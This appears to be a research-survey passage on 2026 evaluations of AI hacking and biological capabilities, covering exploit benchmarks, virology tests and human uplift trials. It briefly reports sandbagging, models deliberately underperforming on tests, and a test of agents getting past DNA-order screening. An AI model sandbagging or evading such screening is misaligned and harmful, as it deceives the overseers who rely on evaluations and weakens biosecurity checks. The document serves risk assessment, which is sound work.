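The largest apparent jump of 2026 was in writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

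The same researchers ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash at each on a five-tier scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases, the second about 100 times, and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, a little more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, and a few in the third and fourth. It also reached the fifth tier, where an attacker takes control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

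The chain calculation predicts this pattern if a severe crash requires a model to get several things right in a row. The numbers also depend on what testers count as a success. *ExploitGym*, a test from several universities, covers 898 known flaws in widely used software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15, about a tenfold difference. If exploits of other flaws also count, the totals are 226 and 36, about a sixfold difference.

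*ExploitBench*, which Carnegie Mellon University developed with the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Chrome. It gives partial credit for 16 separate achievements on the way to full control. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onward made progress on the middle stages, and only Mythos Preview regularly got past the last major barrier. It gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to gain full control did so on two, with the help of proprietary software around it.

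Partial scores on *ExploitBench* don't show whether a model can produce an exploit that an attacker could use. Each score is an average over 16 achievements, so it can rise smoothly while the number of usable exploits stays at zero. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never gained full control.

Anthropic also measured hacking ability in dollars. Its researchers gave models 12 programs that handle cryptocurrency and that real thieves had robbed, then added up how much each model could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. That gain is large, but far smaller than 181 against two. The total depends on so few programs that one more success can change it a lot.

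### The critics

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. As evidence, they most often cited Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works at AISLE, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in the claim that the system around a model matters more than the model. For flaws that Anthropic had showcased, Fort extracted the relevant code and asked small, cheap models whether it was safe.

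All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. One small model worked out the whole problem, a second worked out part of it, and another rated the code robust. No model was best at every task, and on a simple test of recognizing safe code, several small models beat most of the large ones.

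One objection to this comparison is that Fort had already done the hardest part of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, points out that the small models were given the flaw's location and hints about it. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. A follow-up by Fort further weakens the comparison. When six of the models saw the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognized that it was safe in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that reports flaws in nearly all code will also report the real ones, so its correct reports are little evidence of skill.

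Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish, and that Mythos Preview may be distinctly better at building exploits under tight constraints. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort argues that critics had confused these small experiments with AISLE's full system, which has found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software without depending on Mythos.

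Both sides can be largely right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. Fort gives good reason to think that AI had been getting better at finding flaws for some time, and that well-designed systems could already do much of this work with older models. But Fort's experiments do not cast doubt on the exploit counts. Opus 4.6 could find the Firefox flaws but hardly ever exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview could do both. Anthropic later found that its public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

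### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported another jump, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 100% on *ExploitBench*. OpenAI suspected that the training data might have included material about the benchmark's publicly known flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. On these, Astra gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memorization may have contributed to the perfect score, but it can't explain most of the improvement on the newer flaws.

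Both of those tests give the model the location of the flaw. In FrontierCyber, from the security firm Irregular, the model has to find flaws itself. It gets a goal to reach and real, current software and hardware with no planted weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
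|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Most medium and hard challenges stayed unsolved. The difficulty labels are predictions, and they were poor ones for Sol, which did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones. But Astra's success rate rose more than fourfold on the easy challenges and only about twofold on the others. If strict pass marks alone had caused the jump, the hardest solvable challenges should show the largest proportional gain, as they did with Mythos Preview's crashes.

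Astra also did well on attacks with many stages. On CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* had found that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, completed none of the scenarios. On Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra scored 100% both in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. In evasion, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If the evasion tasks reflect what it takes to get past real defences, models are hardly improving at a skill that undefended test networks don't measure, and are improving fastest at the skills that those networks do measure.

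Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI saw Astra build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. This was part of OpenAI's case for declaring that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's assessments were led by experts and may have elicited more of the model's ability. The difference in results matters for hazard because many of the targets whose loss would be catastrophic are presumably among the better defended.

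### Real gains, hard pass marks or a faster trend?

The gains are real, since they appear on tests from AISI, universities and Irregular as well as from the developers, and on flaws too recent for a model to have memorized. Two companies reached a similar level in the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees such abilities as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Consistent with this, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits.

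Hard pass marks explain much of why the gains look so abrupt. Irregular's private tests showed a similar jump months before Mythos Preview. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn, while success on easy and medium tasks had been climbing steadily for 18 months. The software around the models also improved over that period, which probably contributed. Scores on a test seem to jump when models reach its level of difficulty, and scores on harder tests jump later. But an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the number of complete exploits is still a better measure of hazard than the smoother partial scores.

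There is good evidence that progress has also sped up since 2024. Lyptus and METR both find shorter doubling times in recent years than over the whole period, and AISI has shortened its own estimate. The evidence for a further speed-up in 2026 is weaker. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview's general capability arrived at 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, but it infers this from a single release. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two April models were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, and its list of publications up to late October includes no later estimate of the doubling time. Astra's results make an isolated break less likely, but they come from different tests, so nobody can place Astra on the same curve.

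A rough calculation shows how steeply success in these tests rises with capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, or about a sevenfold increase. On *ExploitGym*, successes rose tenfold by the strict count and sixfold by the loose one, which gives an elasticity with respect to time horizon of about 1.2 or 0.9, respectively. The Firefox counts would give an elasticity of more than two if both models made a similar number of attempts. The horizon for Mythos Preview is a projection, and the *ExploitGym* runs had security protections switched off. The same calculation can't yet be done for well-defended systems using FrontierCyber, because neither Sol nor Astra solved any of its elite challenges.

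## Tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning

A computer can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but testing whether a model's biological advice works requires a laboratory. Most biology tests therefore compare a model's written answers with those of experts. Models overtook the experts on many of these tests in 2024 and 2025. Their scores then kept rising, although the latest results are mixed, and it is far less certain how much the hazard rose with them.

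### What the tests involve

One of the best-known question sets is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Virologists wrote the questions, some of which include an image, about problems that come up in laboratory work. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%.

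This all-or-nothing rule exaggerates differences in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and a person or model judged each one independently. A score of 22% would then mean judging 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 61%, about the best that models now achieve, would mean judging 92% correctly. The test score nearly triples when the share of correct judgments rises by less than a fifth.

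Other tests are closer to laboratory work. AISI has models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and other AI models grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. AISI also gives models descriptions or photographs of experiments that have gone wrong and grades their advice on fixing them.

Evaluators give longer tasks to agents, which can use software and search the internet. In one AISI task, a model has to find DNA sequences in online databases and join them into a design for a plasmid, a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the paper that describes it. Another SecureBio test measures whether an agent can get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

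### Passing the experts

The longest public trend comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts, defined as people with PhDs in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience (such as four or more years in biosecurity policy), averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

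In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts. Models first overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model was up to 60% ahead. These percentages are relative to the experts' score of about 38%, so the best model score rose from about 23% to 61% of the available marks in three years, or roughly 13 percentage points a year. AISI describes the improvement since 2024 as continuous.

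Models reached expert level on the more practical tests slightly later. They first beat experts at written troubleshooting in mid-2024, first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and first beat experts at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025. By the end of 2025, the best troubleshooting score was almost 90% above the experts' 44%, or around 83%. Agents were behind. They could find the right sequences for a plasmid but struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

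"Expert level" depends on who the experts are and how hard they find the test. OpenAI compares its models with strong experts, usually at the 80th percentile of a panel. The table shows results for its GPT-5.6 family, released in mid-2026.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Pick every true statement about a virology problem | 31% | 55.5% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |
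| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 84.1% (refusals count as correct) |
| ProtocolQA | Fix errors planted in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% |

The GPT-5.6 models beat the experts at troubleshooting unpublished protocols but not published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the models relied on memory. This is mostly because the experts did much better on the published protocols, while the models' best scores on the two tests differ by less than five points. The expert panels were also small, with 12 and 19 people.

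### GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio has tested several generations of OpenAI models before release. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the strongest model of the GPT-5.6 family scored about 54% on the VCT and beat every individual expert on each of four knowledge tests. Its largest gain was on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 68% on that test, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

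GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did not continue that pattern on every test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" and no distinct step in ability. The model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens. It scored lower than earlier models on World-Class Bio and on a molecular biology test. These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they reflect its capability more than the help an ordinary user could get from it.

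It did about as well on a newer version of the VCT that SecureBio had made harder to pass with shortcuts, which is some evidence that the high score doesn't come from guessing based on the wording of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matches GPT-6.2 Astra on the original VCT, so the result isn't limited to one developer's models.

The results for agents are mixed too. On ReproBAIT, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published tools' performance, depending on the task. On the DNA-screening test, the same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

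GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only about four percentage points higher on the VCT. Biological ability may be growing more slowly than hacking ability. However, the VCT score would probably have risen less than the FrontierCyber count even if the two abilities had grown equally fast, because the score cannot exceed 100% and the test includes many questions that older models could already answer.

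### Tests for the highest danger level

OpenAI's safety policy distinguishes two levels of biological danger. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) associates "High" with a novice pursuing a known pathogen and "Critical" with an expert pursuing a new one. Most of the tests above cover knowledge an expert would already have, so they reveal little about the Critical level. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accordingly lists separate tests for the two levels.

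The Critical level involves designing something new, and OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three design skills using harmless examples. In the first test, the model received 5,000 measurements of how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble and had to predict the results for another 1,000. A perfect ranking would score 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.5 and below the warning threshold of 0.6.

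In the second test, the model had to pick the only one of five similar protein designs that binds to its target. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the threshold at 30%. In the third, the model designed DNA sequences in competition with a free program and had to win 90% of the time to meet the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol met neither threshold.

OpenAI set these last two thresholds after surveying 20 experts. It expects a qualitative change in capability only once the success rate at each step is fairly high, because errors compound, as in the earlier calculation about chains of steps. If that is right, hazard from newly designed pathogens could stay low through several generations of models and then climb steeply. But OpenAI presents this expectation as a hypothesis, and the thresholds rest on expert judgment rather than experiments.

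Newer tests try to measure whether a model can do original research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several that it used on GPT-6.2 Astra:

- Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have memorized them.
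- EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new computational methods for biology. Accuracy and novelty get separate grades, because a model could do well with a standard method or produce an original one that fails.
- A simulated laboratory, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a project lasting several weeks a model can carry out without guidance. The model has to design the experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes.

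OpenAI calls all three exploratory and has no threshold yet for worrying performance in the simulated laboratory. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats with a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that does not refuse requests. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge searching for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. This suggests GPT-6.2 Astra has not reached the last of Esvelt's stages, in which a model can reveal a new threat to anyone. A more knowledgeable user might still get further, as Esvelt did with a much older model. OpenAI keeps the details secret for safety reasons, so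 outsiders can't judge how hard the two experts tried or how close the model came.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better overall on those for the Critical level.

### When a flat score means little

A flat score could mean that models have stopped improving or that the test is saturated and no longer measures differences between them. OpenAI suspects saturation on two tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, where the GPT-5.6 models scored lower than GPT-5.5, and notes that the differences could also be noise. The tacit knowledge test has only 60 questions, so each answer changes the score by 1.7 percentage points.

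Saturation is a less obvious explanation for the flat score on TroubleshootingBench, where the best GPT-5.6 model scored 48%. A test can saturate well below 100% if the remaining questions have disputed answers or the graders reject good ones. But if the questions and grading are sound, more than half of the test is still unsolved, and the flat score is better evidence of a real pause. Someone would have to check the failed answers to tell which is the case.

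SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores from more than three years of models, partly to detect when tests saturate. It combines results from different tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can track progress after the easier tests saturate, as long as SecureBio keeps adding harder ones. Like Epoch's index, it has no natural unit.

A third explanation is that models deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when researchers told it to. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that models did so on the biology tests. By late 2025, AISI had found no case of a model sandbagging without being told to. Still,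 because models might sandbag, a flat or falling score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### Expert scores without a visible rise in harm

Models have outscored biologists on tests for almost three years, with no visible matching rise in biological harm. One explanation is that the tests miss what limits attackers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. The questions also tend to be tidier than real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's new test, BioBasicsBench, instead uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

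The absence of visible harm is weak evidence that hazard hasn't risen, because epidemics started by a lone attacker are so rare. Suppose the yearly chance of one had risen nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%, as in Righetti's estimates, as soon as models passed the experts in early 2024. There would still be about a 97% chance of no such epidemic by the end of 2026.

The scores also deserve to be taken seriously because some of the models' advice works outside the test. AISI checked selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, and *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, likewise cites laboratory validation of such protocols. A model can write a protocol in seconds, whereas an expert needs several hours, and people without contacts in the field may have no expert to ask. Trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's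 help test more directly how much models help.

After working with GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's scientists judged that it meaningfully helped even experts with research that could serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. They thought it could particularly help people with laboratory skills but little experience in computational biology. It still needed human input because of its limited judgment. If an attack needs both sets of skills, a model that supplies one could greatly help people who already have the other.

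Low scores are also more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, so a low score is good evidence that the model adds little hazard, provided the testers got its best performance. A high score removes that evidence but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI was in this position when it first applied its High designation to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Low scores can still be used as evidence that models are below the Critical level, since GPT-5.6 Sol missed all three design thresholds and GPT-6.2 Astra made only small progress on the tests for that level.

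## Experiments with people who have AI help

A model's written answers cause harm only if somebody acts on them. Researchers measure how much a model helps by giving it to some people, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do the same task. They call the difference uplift. In biology, people with AI have done much better than those without it at computer-based tasks, but only slightly better, if at all, in the laboratory. In hacking, a trial found no clear benefit from chatbots, but a few months later AI agents solved the same challenges with almost no human help.

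### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so the trial is better evidence about hazard than about residual risk.

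Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

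With so few completions, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this would detect a true doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time, and a tripling about three times in four.

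The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, around 19% without AI and 40% with it. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had forecast 12% and 27%. One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR, says the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

Partial progress is more informative, because many more people completed part of the work than all of it. AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but meets it among participants who attended nearly every session (80% and 63%). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group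 completed each step except the last step of cloning.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% chance that it helps at all. Because they added this analysis later, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they planned, but it makes a very large effect on single tasks unlikely. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, which would double the hazard from novices if the same number of them tried and they faced no other obstacles.

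Modest gains could also multiply over a sequence of tasks. If AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, they would be almost three times as likely to succeed at all three. But the estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), probably in part because people with AI were no better at finishing the cloning.

An earlier pilot with only ten participants, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also found weak evidence that AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), employees with no lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still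 occur about one time in four.

A second attempt brought the AI group's total to four successes. The paper reports three for the other group but describes only two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that trials like this should study how AI helps or fails instead of aiming for statistical significance. While preparing their own trial, they found that volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with audio and video often got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

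### Bad advice or missing lab skills?

Some commentators took the Active Site result as confirmation that novices lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Others attributed it to the limitations of mid-2025 models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to settle the matter in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND published in November, by going through the participants' lab notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on cloning because part of that task needs no lab skill. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and the right way to join them, which they could do at a computer.

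Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task. Many requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them produced the right result, a success rate at the lab bench of 41%. The rate would be 21% if based on the 56 people whom the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials.

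The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the lab. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the cloning instead of 12. Flawless advice would then have roughly doubled success at this one task, but about 35 people would still have failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. They think a new trial with these models could find more uplift. That seems likely, but the evidence so far is about the quality of the models' advice, not what novices do with it.

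Some of their SecureBio colleagues go further and question whether lab inexperience protects anyone. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge", or unwritten know-how, lumps together very different skills. It estimates that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a problem that no manual covers. It also argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

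The Active Site trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture within eight weeks without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for novices because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Jia and colleagues' other examples are the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM competition in biological engineering each year. They are weaker evidence because most of these students and graduates have teachers, classmates and a working lab.

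More than half of the trial participants with a workable cloning plan still failed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Active Site also supplied the lab and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. An attacker working alone would have to find a lab and materials and complete the tasks as one continuous project. However, a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks.

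Experts outside SecureBio also disagree about tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 notes that the experts surveyed generally consider it important, but that some think people overstate it as a barrier.

Novices' success could climb quickly as models stop making mistakes if bad advice is the main bottleneck, but if lab skill is, success would rise slowly however good the advice became. The cloning results suggest that both matter. Of the 48 people with AI who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had one that could have. Better models could help many of the 31, but it's unclear how much they would help the 17.

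### Computer-based biology with the same models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect when people did all their work at a computer. The researchers gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues call this a 4.16-fold gain (2.63 to 6.87), but that is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5.

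Participants in both this study and the Active Site trial could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference in results. The same generation of models gave a gain of about 3.5-fold on biology questions and perhaps 1.4-fold on laboratory tasks.

Strict scoring accounts for part of the gap. The Virology Capabilities Test marks an answer wrong if it misjudges even one statement. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, more than five times as high. If each question had six independent statements, as assumed earlier, these scores would mean that novices judged 61% of statements correctly without AI and 81% with it, an improvement of about a third.

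AI may also help most when information is hard to find. In one long virology exercise, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the paper that the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left AI little to add. The result is less reliable because the participants' instructions omitted something and the models refused some requests. Much of what a would-be attacker needs to know may also be public, but a novice would have to recognize which papers matter.

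Novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while a model on its own scored 49%. The novices were therefore getting only part of the help available to them, and a more skilled user or a better way of using the same model could raise uplift without any improvement in the model itself. About 90% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

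### Planning trials with successive models

The studies described so far let participants choose among many models, so they can't show how uplift changes from one model to the next. Anthropic has run similar trials with several of its models in turn. Participants in these trials write a plan but don't carry it out, and they use versions of the models with safeguards removed. OpenAI and RAND ran planning studies in 2024 and found no statistically significant benefit, but the models they used are now far out of date.

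In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten novices had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70x and 2.53x. An earlier round with Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an uplift of 1.53x. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

The control group's score limits how high a ratio like this can go. When people without AI score 25%, a perfect plan scores only four times as high. Anthropic had named a fivefold uplift as one sign of significant additional risk, but no model could have reached it in this trial. If control groups improve, for example because the internet becomes more useful, the maximum ratio falls further.

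Another trial comes closer to a series of results across models. PhD biologists with no experience of weapons work write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders check for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic published the results for the first three models in the table with the release of Opus 4.5, and for the last two with Mythos Preview.

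| Model | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Average score | Uplift over internet alone | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.6 | 0.40 | 1.32× | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 1.82× | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 or 5.8 | 0.67 | 1.97× | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | – | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | about 0.64 | 1.7× or 2.4× | 3 |

Critical failures fell by more than half from the first model to the last, so the general direction is clear, but the trials differ too much to form a curve. Participants with Opus 4.5 had twice as many days as those with Opus 4, and the control group's average score also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.34. Each group had about a dozen people at most. Opus 4.6 seems to have helped less than its predecessor, but luck or the shorter time is a more likely explanation than a worse model.

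The scores for Mythos Preview are also uncertain, because Anthropic plotted them in a chart without stating the numbers. From the chart, people with Mythos Preview appear to have scored about 0.64 and the control group either 0.37 or 0.27, which makes the uplift either 1.7-fold or 2.4-fold. The order of the models also depends on the measure, with Mythos Preview slightly behind Opus 4.5 on score but well ahead on avoiding critical failures.

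The number of critical failures is the more relevant measure of hazard, because a protocol has to avoid all of them. The best protocols written with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview still had two. But a gradual decline in the average number of failures could make protocols with no critical failures much more common. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, people who averaged 4.3 would avoid all of them 0.7% of the time. At an average of 1.8, which Anthropic would consider notable, they would do so 15% of the time.

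But the failures are surely not independent, and a few that persist from model to model could be a bottleneck. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with access to more software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists' protocols. So in this task, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people added little to what the model could do alone.

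By the time of Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic had turned to team exercises. In one, it paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using AI and asked each pair to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance about one time in five.

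Expert graders estimated that such plans would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while the pairs had spent 16 hours. The time saved is therefore based on the graders' judgment. The exercise suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but it doesn't show how much better anyone did because of AI, since every pair had Mythos 5.

Results changed less in the exercises closest to a real catastrophe. Ten biologists working with Mythos Preview produced no plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The graders found the results similar to those with earlier models. Five teams of three working with Mythos 5 reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all their plans had critical gaps.

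The two exercises also differ too much to compare directly, because one used individuals and the other used teams that included someone skilled with AI. Together, Anthropic's trials show that models have become more useful for planning, but not whether the chance of a workable plan is rising smoothly, steeply or hardly at all.

### No laboratory trials with experts

Anthropic's trials with experts tested only written plans, and the laboratory trials used novices. No published trial appears to compare experienced biologists with and without AI in the laboratory. This is a serious gap, because Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that an attack with many steps would most likely come from a capable actor. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions, so results from novices may be weak evidence about experts.

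There is some indirect evidence that AI could help experts in the lab. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the procedure became 79 times as efficient. The experiments measured the yield of only one procedure, so we can't infer from them how much more often a biologist would succeed at a whole project with AI help.

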